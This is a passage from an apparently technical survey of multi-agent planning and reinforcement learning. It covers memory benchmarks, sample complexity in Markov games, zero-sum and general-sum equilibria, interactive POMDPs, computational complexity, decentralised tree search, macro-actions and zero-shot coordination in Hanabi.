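| SMAX, both versions | Team combat modelled on StarCraft | 12 of 12 |
| MaBrax | Controlling parts of one robot's body | 1 of 5 |
| Hanabi | Card game in which players cannot see their own cards | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original | Cooking together in full view | 0 of 5 |
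| Overcooked V2 | Cooking with hidden information | 0 of 11 |

Memory brought a statistically significant gain in 16 of the 37 scenarios, so high scores on the other 21 are weak evidence that a method can handle hidden states. The box-pushing benchmark for planners has the same weakness.

A zero in the table does not prove that a task needs no memory. Hidden information is central to Hanabi, and Tessera and colleagues conclude that IPPO and MAPPO failed to use their memory well there. The results depend on these two algorithms as well as on the tasks, and a stronger algorithm might benefit from memory in more scenarios. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that recurrent policies won by a large margin on a task redesigned to require memory.

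Tessera and colleagues also tried to measure whether agents rely on one another's private information. They estimated how much one agent's history helps predict another's action when the second agent's own history is known, and reported a positive value in 26 scenarios. But for agents that act separately, the true value is always zero, because each agent chooses its action from its own history alone. The positive values must come from errors in the estimates or from incomplete records of the histories. The memory results compare actual scores, so this problem does not affect them.

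### How many samples a large team needs

Theorists have studied how much experience agents need, mostly in *Markov games*, which are MMDPs where each agent may have its own reward. Every agent sees the state, so the results do not directly apply to Dec-POMDPs.

The direct approach estimates the model by sampling every joint action in every state, and then plans as if the estimates were exact. According to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the number of samples it needs, ignoring constants and logarithms, is

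$$\frac{|S|\,h^4\prod_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The product is the number of joint actions, which is nearly ten million for ten agents with five actions each.

In *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, Song, Mei and Bai (2021) replaced the product with the largest single action count, which is five in this example. For each state and time step, each agent stores one value and the probabilities of its own actions, without estimating the value of joint actions. It updates the probabilities with a *no-regret* algorithm, which guarantees an average reward nearly as high as that of the best fixed action in hindsight. This guarantee holds however the rewards change, so it holds even while the other agents are learning.

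The tradeoff is a weaker result. If each agent's average regret approaches zero, their play over time approximates a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint policy, possibly coordinated by a shared random signal, in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a policy of its own. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, but so do many other joint policies. Chen and colleagues describe Q-FTRL, a method that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium when the agents can sample any state and joint action from a simulator. The number of samples it needs depends on the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 50 for the ten agents.

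Nash equilibria are much harder to learn. Song and colleagues cite a proof that when agents have different rewards, the number of samples must in the worst case grow exponentially with the number of agents, even in a one-step game with two actions each. They also give an algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in a class of games that includes teams with a shared reward. The number of episodes it needs depends on the sum of the agents' action counts. One agent at a time improves its policy by single-agent learning while the others keep theirs fixed, so each learner faces a stationary problem.

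For a team, a Nash equilibrium is a person-by-person optimal joint policy. "Both B" in the Climb Game qualifies, although it earns 7 and the best pair earns 11. No method can find the best joint policy in every team problem with so few samples. Suppose exactly one of the ten agents' joint actions earns 1 and all the others earn 0. Each failed try rules out only the joint action tried, so to find the good one the agents need nearly five million tries on average.

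Equilibria that are easier to carry out take more experience to learn. Song and colleagues' method finds coarse correlated equilibria with a number of samples that grows as $h^5|S|\max_i|A_i|/\varepsilon^2$, but its policies may depend on the whole history and on a shared random signal. For policies that depend only on the current state and time step, the best bound that *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) cites is $h^6|S|^2\max_i|A_i|/\varepsilon^2$, which is larger by a factor of $h|S|$.

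All of these counts grow with the number of states, which is a problem when the state is, for example, a camera image. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) avoids this by assuming that each agent's values are linear in a limited number of known features. The experience needed then grows polynomially with the complexity of each agent's own set of value functions. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extends such guarantees to agents that prepare for the worst case among transition probabilities close to the estimated ones. These results also concern equilibria, so a team that relies on them may still miss its best joint policy.

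## When the agents have different goals

When agents share a reward, a single joint policy can be best for all of them. If each agent has its own reward, a joint policy that is good for one may be bad for another, so the planner has no single number to maximise. The usual substitute for an optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the basic model, the *stochastic game*, in 1953. It is another name for the Markov game, a tuple

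$$\langle I,\,S,\,\{A_i\},\,T,\,\{R_i\},\,\gamma\rangle$$

in which every agent sees the state and agent $i$ receives $R_i(s,\mathbf a)$. A *partially observable stochastic game*, or POSG, adds the private observations $\{\Omega_i\}$, the observation function $O$ and the starting distribution $b_0$. A Dec-POMDP is a POSG whose agents all have the same reward function.

### Pure conflict keeps the Bellman equation

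In a two-agent *zero-sum* game, $R_2=-R_1$, so one number per state describes both agents' prospects. If $V$ estimates agent 1's future reward, each state $s$ has a state game whose entries are

$$Q(s,a_1,a_2)=R_1(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,V(s')$$

Agent 1 picks action probabilities $x$ to make the result large, and agent 2 picks $y$ to make it small. The Bellman equation becomes

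$$V^*(s)=\max_x\min_y\sum_{a_1,a_2}x(a_1)\,y(a_2)\,Q^*(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum does not change the result. Each state game therefore has a single value, and every equilibrium yields it. The agents do not need a convention for choosing an equilibrium, because any optimal policy of one forms an equilibrium with any optimal policy of the other.

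Value iteration also converges as before. If two estimates of $V$ differ by at most $\delta$, the entries of their state games differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Either agent could keep its old action probabilities and lose at most $\gamma\delta$, so the values of the state games also differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

Garrido-Merchán works through a game with two states that alternate whatever the agents do, with $\gamma=0.9$. The table gives agent 1's reward.

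| Agent 1's action | State A, agent 2 left | State A, agent 2 right | State B, agent 2 left | State B, agent 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Right | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In state A, both agents should toss a fair coin, and the immediate value is 0. In state B, agent 1 should also toss a fair coin, which earns it 1 on average whichever action agent 2 picks. Agent 2 can keep that average from exceeding 1 by going left two-thirds of the time. So $V(A)=0.9\,V(B)$ and $V(B)=1+0.9\,V(A)$, which gives $V(A)\approx 4.74$ and $V(B)\approx 5.26$.

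Randomising is essential here, although it never helps a team that remembers everything. If agent 1 follows a deterministic policy and agent 2 knows it, agent 1 can guarantee itself only −1 in state A and 0 in state B, for a total of −5.26 starting from state A.

A high score against one opponent is also no evidence that a policy is good. Garrido-Merchán evaluates a policy for agent 1 that goes left 80% of the time against an agent 2 that goes left 25% of the time. Agent 1 scores 6.71 from state A, which is more than the value of the game. The same policy scores −1.26 against the opponent's best response.

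At each state, the planner now solves a linear program instead of picking the largest number. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) treats this as a generalisation of the maximum. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also takes more computation. Evaluating a policy in an MDP only requires solving linear equations, as *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) points out, but in a zero-sum game the planner has to find the opponent's best reply, which means solving a whole MDP at every round.

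Another advantage of the recursive method, which works state by state, is that it finds a policy that is optimal even in states the agents never reach while following it. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) notes that one could instead list whole policies and solve a single huge game. An equilibrium of that game may prescribe bad actions in the states the agents never reach.

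These results require two agents. Any two-agent game becomes a three-agent zero-sum game if we add an agent that has no choices and receives minus the sum of the others' rewards, so with more than two agents, the zero-sum condition alone doesn't make a game easier to solve. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) studies larger zero-sum games in which agents interact in pairs. If the network of pairs is a star, value iteration finds stationary equilibria, in which agents use the same decision rule at every step. The paper shows that computing these equilibria is intractable for other networks.

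### When a state has several values

Suppose two agents each go left or right and earn nothing if they choose different sides. If both go left, agent 1 earns 2 and agent 2 earns 1. If both go right, the rewards are reversed. Both outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses its favourite side with probability 2/3, and each earns 2/3 on average.

The state game is therefore worth 2, 1 or 2/3 to agent 1, depending on the equilibrium. If agent 1 can take a safe reward of 1.5 instead, it should enter this state only if the equilibrium worth 2 would follow. Agents with a shared reward also had to select an equilibrium, but they agreed on the value of the best one.

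A selection rule gives each state a definite value, but it can prevent convergence. Suppose the rule picks the equilibrium with the largest total reward. The two equilibria on matching sides both have a total of 3, so an error of 0.01 in one entry can change which one the rule picks, and with it agent 1's value from 2 to 1. A sweep can then enlarge an error instead of shrinking it. Garrido-Merchán notes that the convergence theorem for Nash-Q, a learning method that uses equilibrium values in this way, assumes that either every state game that comes up during learning has an outcome that is best for all agents, or every one has a saddle point, as in a zero-sum game.

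### Action values that do not determine a policy

In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman found a problem that no selection rule can fix. Their example has two states and a discount factor of 3/4, and only one agent has a choice in each state.

| State and decision maker | Action | Next state | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, agent 1 | Keep | 1 | 1 | 0 |
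| State 1, agent 1 | Send | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, agent 2 | Keep | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, agent 2 | Send | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent can send or keep. Agent 2 prefers to do the same as agent 1, while agent 1 prefers to do the opposite of agent 2. So no deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium, even though the agents never act at the same time and nothing is hidden.

In the only stationary equilibrium, agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability $q=5/12$. An agent randomises only if both its actions are equally good. Keeping forever is worth $1/(1-0.75)=4$ to agent 1, so sending must also be worth 4, which means state 2 must be worth $4/0.75=16/3$. In state 2, agent 1 gets $3+0.75\times16/3=7$ if agent 2 keeps and $0.75\times4=3$ if it sends. Its expected value there is $7-4q$, and setting this equal to $16/3$ gives $q=5/12$.

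Agent 2's action values are 4 for both keeping and sending, so it is indifferent between them. These values don't determine how often it should send, because that depends on what makes agent 1 indifferent. Suppose agent 1's reward for sending and its reward when agent 2 keeps both increase by 0.25. The equilibrium value of $q$ then rises to 1/2, and state 2 is worth 5 to agent 1. Agent 1's value for sending is $0.25+0.75\times5=4$, and its value when agent 2 keeps is $3.25+0.75\times5=7$. The equilibrium policy has changed, although every action value is the same as before.

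Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has such a twin. An algorithm that computes action values and then derives a stationary policy from them alone must therefore fail on at least one game of each pair. The researchers mention that storing the state values too might avoid this failure. This works in the example, since $7-4q=16/3$ and $7-4q=5$ have different solutions, but they knew of no algorithm that used this approach.

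Value iteration on the original game, starting from zero, produces these choices:

| Sweep | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Keep | Send | Send | Keep | Keep | Keep | Send |
| Agent 2 | Keep | Keep | Send | Send | Keep | Keep | Keep |

From the second sweep on, the pattern repeats every five sweeps and never approaches the stationary equilibrium. Each sweep still gives the correct answer for a game with that many steps left. Zinkevich and colleagues therefore propose a *cyclic equilibrium*, in which agents with a common clock repeat a fixed sequence of decision rules and no agent gains by departing from it. Here the sequence is the five pairs in reverse order.

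They also tested value iteration on random games. In 99.99% of turn-taking games, it found a cycle of at most 100 steps. In about half the games where it found no stationary equilibrium, no deterministic one existed. They then tried eight variants on games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per agent. In 26% of these games, no variant converged to a stationary equilibrium, but one variant reached a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of all these games.

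### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

An agent can also ignore equilibria and plan using its own predictions of what the others will do. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011, originally 2005) developed this idea into the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. Agent 1 keeps a belief over pairs $(s,m_2)$, where $m_2$ is a model of agent 2. The model may be a simple rule, such as a finite-state controller, or describe a rational planner with its own belief, rewards and observation probabilities.

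If agent 2 is rational, it may also be modelling agent 1, so the beliefs can nest forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite level. A level-0 agent has a belief over states only and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-$l$ agent has a belief over states and models of the other agent up to level $l-1$. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes these finitely nested models as the computable counterparts of general I-POMDPs.

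Take a two-agent tiger problem in which each agent's own action earns it the same reward as in the single-agent version. Each agent also hears whether the other's door creaks, with 90% accuracy. Agent 1 is at level 1 and knows that agent 2 starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Agent 1 listens and updates its belief as follows:

1. It solves agent 2's POMDP at 0.5 and predicts that agent 2 will listen.
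2. It works out what agent 2 could hear and what agent 2 would then believe, which is 0.85 after a sound from the left and 0.15 after one from the right.
3. It hears the tiger on the left and no creak, and reweights the possibilities.

| Tiger | Agent 2's belief that it is on the left | Before agent 1's sound | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
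| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent 1 now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and with probability 0.745 that agent 2 thinks so too. It can predict agent 2's next action by solving agent 2's POMDP at each of the two beliefs agent 2 might hold. Agent 1 needs this prediction because if agent 2 opens a door, the tiger will move and agent 1's evidence will be worthless.

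A level-0 agent assumes that the other agent opens each door with probability 0.1 at every step. In a three-step example, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's level-1 agent computed probabilities of 0.009 and 0.025 for the two doors at the second step, so it could rely more on what it heard. Its expected reward was higher than the level-0 agent's at horizons 2 and 3.

This belief has the properties that make POMDPs manageable. It summarises the agent's whole history, value iteration converges, and the value function for a finite horizon is piecewise linear and convex. Beliefs and policies no longer depend on each other circularly, as they do in a Dec-POMDP, because agent 1 starts with a fixed set of models and works upwards from level 0. The quality of its conclusions is therefore limited by the quality of those models.

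### What the cut-off costs

With at most $M$ models at each level, a level-$l$ agent has to solve about $M^l$ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. As with POMDPs, planning is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon and undecidable for an infinite one.

An agent can also be wrong about an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if they choose the same side and loses 1 to agent 2 otherwise. If agent 1 reasons at level 1 and expects agent 2 always to go left, it will go left too. A level-2 agent 2 that models this correctly will go right and win 1.

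Agent 1 can still lose if it learns from experience. If it counts agent 2's past moves and plays the best reply, an opponent that knows this rule can keep the same counts, predict each move and win every round in which agent 1 doesn't toss a coin to break a tie. Agent 1 could guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin every round, which is the equilibrium policy. But against an opponent that always goes left, that policy still averages 0, while the level-1 agent wins every round.

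Adding levels of modeling helps an agent only until its opponent adds one more. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi attribute the difficulty to self-reference, because an agent with no limit on levels would have to model the other agent's model of it. They compare the impossibility of such unlimited modeling to the halting problem.

### Planning against an opponent with hidden information

In a zero-sum POSG, two agents with opposed rewards act on separate histories. The game still has a single value for a finite horizon, but neither agent knows the current occupancy state because the opponent's decision rules are secret. The agents therefore cannot simply plan over occupancy states as a Dec-POMDP planner does. That planner always knows the current occupancy state because a team can agree on its decision rules in advance.

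*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) explains why earlier conversions of these games into fully observed games failed. Some used a central planner that chose decision rules based on an occupancy state neither agent could observe. Another assumed that both agents publicly commit to their policies. As a result, a policy from the converted game could leave an agent open to exploitation in the original game.

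Escudie and colleagues' conversion gives each agent a separate planning state, the set of all occupancy states consistent with its own decision rules so far, whatever the opponent has done. An agent can update this set without knowing the opponent's rules. The two sets share exactly one occupancy state, the actual one. They prove that the conversion preserves the values of joint policies, the equilibria and the limits on what each agent knows. They then apply point-based value iteration (PBVI), which computes values at a sample of occupancy states and finds policies within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

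The number of sampled points grows quickly with the horizon, and many may be irrelevant. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, published in October 2026, avoid this by keeping one current policy per agent. Each round has three parts:

1. The planner follows the current policies forwards from the start to obtain one occupancy state per time step.
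2. Working backwards, it solves a linear program for each agent to find the decision rule with the best guaranteed result. The program assumes that the agent will keep its current policy afterwards and that the opponent will reply as well as possible.
3. It mixes the new rule into the old one with a small weight $\alpha_k$ and adds some random exploration.

As in RS-CPI, the mixing prevents sudden policy changes. The exploration ensures that every history can occur, so the planner still learns what to do if the opponent makes an unusual move.

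The policies converge with probability one to the set of Nash equilibria if $\sum_k\alpha_k=\infty$ and $\sum_k\alpha_k^2<\infty$, which $\alpha_k=1/k$ satisfies. The theorem also requires exact solutions of the linear programs, enough exploration and several regularity conditions. It gives no convergence rate, so it cannot be used to judge how good the policies are after a given number of rounds.

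The experiments measured *exploitability*, which is how much an agent could gain by switching to its best reply. The table also includes CFR+, which adjusts each agent's policy according to its regret at each history.

| Problem and horizon | Value found by the new method | Exploitability: new method | PBVI | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel, 10 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Broadcast channel, 100 | 1.06 | 0.03 | Out of time | 0.2 |
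| Matching pennies, 50 | 10 | 0 | Out of time | 0.03 |
| Recycling, 10 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Recycling, 100 | 4.9 | 0.68 | Out of time | 2 |
| Adversarial tiger, 10 | −1.97 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The new method scales better than PBVI, but PBVI finds safer policies in the recycling and tiger problems at horizon 10. An exploitability of 0.68 in a game with a value of about 4.9 is also far from an equilibrium. At horizon 100, the new method took between a fifth and a third as long as CFR+, partly because the times for CFR+ include a separate calculation of exploitability, which the new method produces as a by-product.

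The running times are also erratic. In matching pennies, the new method took six times as long at horizon 10 as at horizon 25, although Escudie and colleagues state that its computation time grows in proportion to the horizon.

### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the question is how hard it is to find one. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions must exist by an argument related to fixed points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in the class, called PPAD-complete.

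| Game | What the planner computes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum stochastic game, two agents, fixed $\gamma$ | Approximate value | Polynomial |
| One-state game with general rewards | Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| One-state game with general rewards | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Polynomial |
| Stochastic game with general rewards | Stationary coarse correlated equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
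| Stochastic game with general rewards | Time-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium | Polynomial |
| POSG between two teams of at least two agents | Whether one team can guarantee a positive reward | NEXP$^{\text{NP}}$-complete |
| Finitely nested I-POMDP, finite horizon | Best reply to the modelled agents | PSPACE-hard |

Coarse correlated equilibria, which allow a shared random signal, are easy to compute in a one-state game, but not in a stochastic game if the decision rule must be the same at every step. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard with two agents.

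That proof used games in which the agents take turns. Only one agent's choice matters in each state, so there is nothing to correlate, and a coarse correlated equilibrium is in effect a Nash equilibrium. In July 2026, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues showed in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that the problem remains hard even when correlation is possible, in games where one agent controls all the transitions and each agent has only two actions. It becomes easy if, in addition, only the other agent affects the rewards.

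Time-dependent equilibria are easier to compute because a planner can work backwards, solving each state game with future values it has already found. In a stationary equilibrium, the policy determines the values and must also be an equilibrium given those values, so the planner has to find both at once. In the two-state game above, backward induction gives a correct answer for every horizon, but these answers never converge as the horizon grows. Farina and colleagues describe another way around this difficulty for games with one controller. If the agents can draw a single random seed at the start and use it throughout, no-regret learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently.

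Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* studies whether, when information is hidden, a team has policies that earn a positive reward whatever an opposing team does. An algorithm can guess the first team's policies, which may be exponentially long, but must then check that no opposing policies defeat them. This check accounts for the "NP" added to NEXP in the problem's complexity class, NEXP^NP. The proof adapts the tiling proof for Dec-POMDPs, but now the question is whether there is a valid tiling whose last row is not the first row of any valid tiling. The first team has to know such a tiling, and the second tries to produce a valid tiling that starts with its last row.

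Under this definition, a team fails even if its opponents can stop it only by ruining themselves. *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Allen, 2015) requires the team to earn a positive reward only when its opponents also earn one. The problem is still complete for the same complexity class, and this result holds for teams of any size.

Two opponents can be easier to plan for than two partners. If each agent remembers everything and may randomise, the planner can describe each agent's policy by weights on that agent's possible sequences of actions and observations. The expected reward then depends on products of the two agents' weights. When one agent maximises the reward and the other minimises it, the problem becomes a linear program whose size is proportional to that of the game tree. When both maximise it, the problem is non-convex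 and has person-by-person optimal solutions, which neither agent can improve alone, that are far from the best. For horizons shorter than the number of states, solving the linear program takes exponential time, while the team problem is NEXP-complete.

### Equilibrium or best reply

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object to using equilibrium as a guide to action. A game may have many equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, and an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do if it thinks the others will not play their part in that equilibrium.

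In two-agent zero-sum games, it matters little which equilibrium an agent plans for or whether its opponent plays an equilibrium policy. Every equilibrium gives the agent the same expected return, and any equilibrium policy for one agent forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. An equilibrium policy also guarantees the agent at least that expected return against any opponent. Against a weak opponent it may do worse than a best reply, but the agent can use it without a model of the opponent.

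With general rewards, both objections are serious. In the game where each agent prefers a different side, the agents may follow different equilibria and earn nothing, just as they could with a shared reward. If agent 1 has a model of its partner, it can do better by going left when it thinks the partner will go left with probability above 1/3, and right otherwise. But if each agent expects its partner to insist on the partner's preferred side, each goes to that side and they again earn nothing.

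The two views would agree if agents that plan against models eventually reached an equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave open when this happens, but cite encouraging results by Kalai and Lehrer on repeated games. These results require that each agent's initial beliefs not rule out what the other agents will actually do. Later work extended the results to I-POMDPs and found that natural beliefs with this property are hard to construct. A finitely nested agent rules out any behaviour that none of its models reproduces, and an opponent that reasons one level deeper may behave in such a way.

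## What the models assume about the team, the clock and the planner

A Dec-POMDP assumes that one planner computes all the local policies from one model and that every agent knows the policies its partners will follow. Agents therefore can't be wrong about their partners, as they can when each relies on its own model of them. A Dec-POMDP also assumes that all agents act in step, that the team stays fixed, and that the lists of states, actions and observations are complete from the start. Each of these assumptions fails for some ordinary team. The model can describe some of these situations only at a prohibitive size, and others not at all.

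### Planning without a central planner

An ambulance service moves its vehicles between depots as calls come in. No planner can prepare a policy for every pattern of calls in advance, so the service has to plan during the day. Planning for all the vehicles together is slow, since five vehicles can occupy 20 depots in $20\times19\times18\times17\times16=1{,}860{,}480$ ways. *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems* (2020) describes an alternative in which each vehicle plans only its own moves. Each vehicle then compares 20 depots, but has to predict where the others will go.

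Planners of this kind use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures, stores the results in a tree of action sequences, and runs more simulations on promising branches. In Dec-MCTS, which Best and colleagues published in 2019, each robot searches a tree of its own actions and periodically sends the others a compressed version so that they can update their predictions of its actions. According to the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), Dec-MCTS had a median score 7% higher than a single search over the robots' joint actions. The single search had a much larger tree to explore, so its disadvantage might disappear with more computing time.

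*United We Stand* (2024) cites a proof that Dec-MCTS converges, which here means that each robot settles on one action sequence. The paper also shows that this can cause problems if a teammate then breaks down. Each robot scores a sequence by its marginal contribution, the team's total with that sequence minus the total without it. Suppose two sites are worth 10 and 6, each counts only once, and robot 2 is going to the first while robot 1 goes to the second. If robot 2 breaks down, robot 1 should switch to the site worth 10. But robot 1's current plan still scores 6, and the other site scored 0 in its old simulations because robot 2 was already going there. The paper proves that when contributions shrink as teammates do more, losing a teammate never lowers a robot's score for the plan it has settled on, so a falling score cannot signal that the robot needs a new plan.

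In *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models*, Czechowski and Oliehoek (2020) replace the messages with neural networks that predict teammates' actions from earlier runs. If only one agent updates its predictions at a time and the networks are perfectly accurate, each round improves the joint policy until it reaches a Nash equilibrium. For a team, this guarantees only that no agent can improve the result by changing its own policy alone (person-by-person optimality), so the joint policy may still be far from the best one.

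The Dec-POMDP does not require a central planner, because the value of a joint policy doesn't depend on who computed it. The model could include the planning process, but it would then be prohibitively large, because the state would have to contain every agent's search tree and each simulation would be an action. A Dec-POMDP cannot represent agents that start with different models of the world, because it has only one transition function and one starting distribution.

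### Actions of different lengths

Suppose one robot needs two minutes for each delivery and another needs three. If both must choose their next actions at the same moment, the faster robot waits a minute after each delivery, and together they make eight deliveries in 12 minutes. If each starts a new delivery as soon as it is free, they make ten. *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes using Belief Space Macro-actions* (2015) gives this idle time as a reason to let robots decide asynchronously.

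Dec-POMDPs assume that all actions take the same time, but they can still represent robots whose actions differ in length. A planner can use steps of one second and record in the state what each robot is doing. *Learning Multi-Robot Decentralized Macro-Action-Based Policies via a Centralized Q-Net* (2019) calls Dec-POMDPs inapplicable to real teams of robots because of the equal-time assumption, but that claim is too strong if it is about what the model can express. Turn-taking is even simpler to represent. *ToM2Vec* (2026) does it by giving inactive agents an action that does nothing.

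Short steps are a problem because they greatly increase the number of possible policies. An agent in four-step Dec-Tiger has about 14 million local policies. If each step took a minute and the agent could reconsider every second, it would make 240 decisions, and the number of its local policies would have more than $10^{71}$ digits.

*Macro-actions* avoid this by letting an agent commit to a longer activity, such as driving to a room. *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) defines one as

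$$m_i=\langle I_{m_i},\,\pi_{m_i},\,\beta_{m_i}\rangle$$

where $I_{m_i}$ specifies when agent $i$ may start the activity, $\pi_{m_i}$ chooses its ordinary actions along the way, and $\beta_{m_i}$ determines when it stops. A Dec-POMDP with macro-actions is called a MacDec-POMDP.

With macro-actions, an agent chooses a new action only when its current one ends, rather than at every time step. It then receives a *macro-observation*, and its high-level policy $\Psi_i$ maps its history of macro-actions and macro-observations to the next macro-action. At a given moment, two agents may therefore have made different numbers of decisions, and one may be choosing while the other is partway through a macro-action.

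The value of a joint policy still counts ordinary time steps, as *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows:

$$V(\Psi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\;\Big|\;b_0,\pi,\Psi\Big]$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a delivery worth 10 that finishes on the second step adds 9 to the value, and one that finishes on the third adds 8.1. If the planner discounted once per decision, the two deliveries would have the same value. The planner therefore also needs the probability of each possible duration for every macro-action.

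However, macro-actions restrict the policies that agents can follow. A robot driving across a building cannot stop to help its partner unless the stopping rule covers that event, so the best policy with macro-actions may be worse than the best one without them. Macro-actions also don't lower the worst-case complexity, because a macro-action may last a single step, so the model includes every ordinary Dec-POMDP. Someone also has to supply good macro-actions. For example, *ToMacVF* (2025), a learning method, trains agents to choose among macro-actions but does not train the lower-level policies that carry them out.

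### Partners who trained separately

Centralised training lets agents develop shared conventions, but self-driving cars from different companies have to share a road without having trained together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) define *zero-shot coordination* as the problem of finding the learning rule that independent designers should agree on if they cannot agree on policies.

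In a simple example, two agents each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. Agents that train separately have no way to agree on one of the nine, so if they choose among those, they match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one whose reward differs from the others.

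Other-Play, the learning rule that Hu, Lerer and colleagues propose, finds this lever by maximising

$$\mathbb E_{\phi}\big[V(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a random symmetry, a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the problem unchanged. In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine identical levers, so choosing any one of them is worth 0.11 and choosing the tenth is worth 0.9. The designer has to know the symmetries in advance.

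The main test is the card game Hanabi. Two to five players see one another's cards but not their own, and try to play cards of each colour in ascending order. They can communicate only through what they play and a limited supply of hints about a card's colour or number. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes end the game. Hints can easily become private codes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues describe one agent that hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took it to mean "play your second card".

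Agents trained together scored 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with separately trained partners. Other-Play, which shuffled the card colours during training, raised the second score to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict whether each card was playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a standard one.

Other-Play did less well with three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play's score fell from 23.98 to 17.36 when the agents had trained separately. The paper proposes that agents instead interpret past actions as if a fixed policy, such as random play, had chosen them. A hint then conveys only its literal content, so no private code can form. Repeating the training with the learned policy as the new fixed policy lets agents add conventions step by step.

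In November 2025, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues got better results from a much simpler change (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*). They used ordinary independent PPO but increased the entropy bonus, a standard term that rewards agents for acting more randomly during training. After training, the agents always take their most probable action.

| Players | Low bonus, trained together | Low bonus, trained separately | High bonus, trained together | High bonus, trained separately |
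|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With five players, a network that processes public and private information separately raised the last score to 23.59. Agents with the low bonus look excellent until they play with new partners, and larger groups fail almost completely.

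Forkel and colleagues prove that, with a large enough bonus, learning leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry. The proof assumes that agents store a separate probability for each action after each history and follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The resulting policy is not necessarily good. In their cat-and-dog game, Alice sees which animal is present and Bob must guess which one it is, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if wrong. Alice can signal with a lamp, show Bob the animal, which reduces the team's reward by 3, or end the game for a reward of 1.

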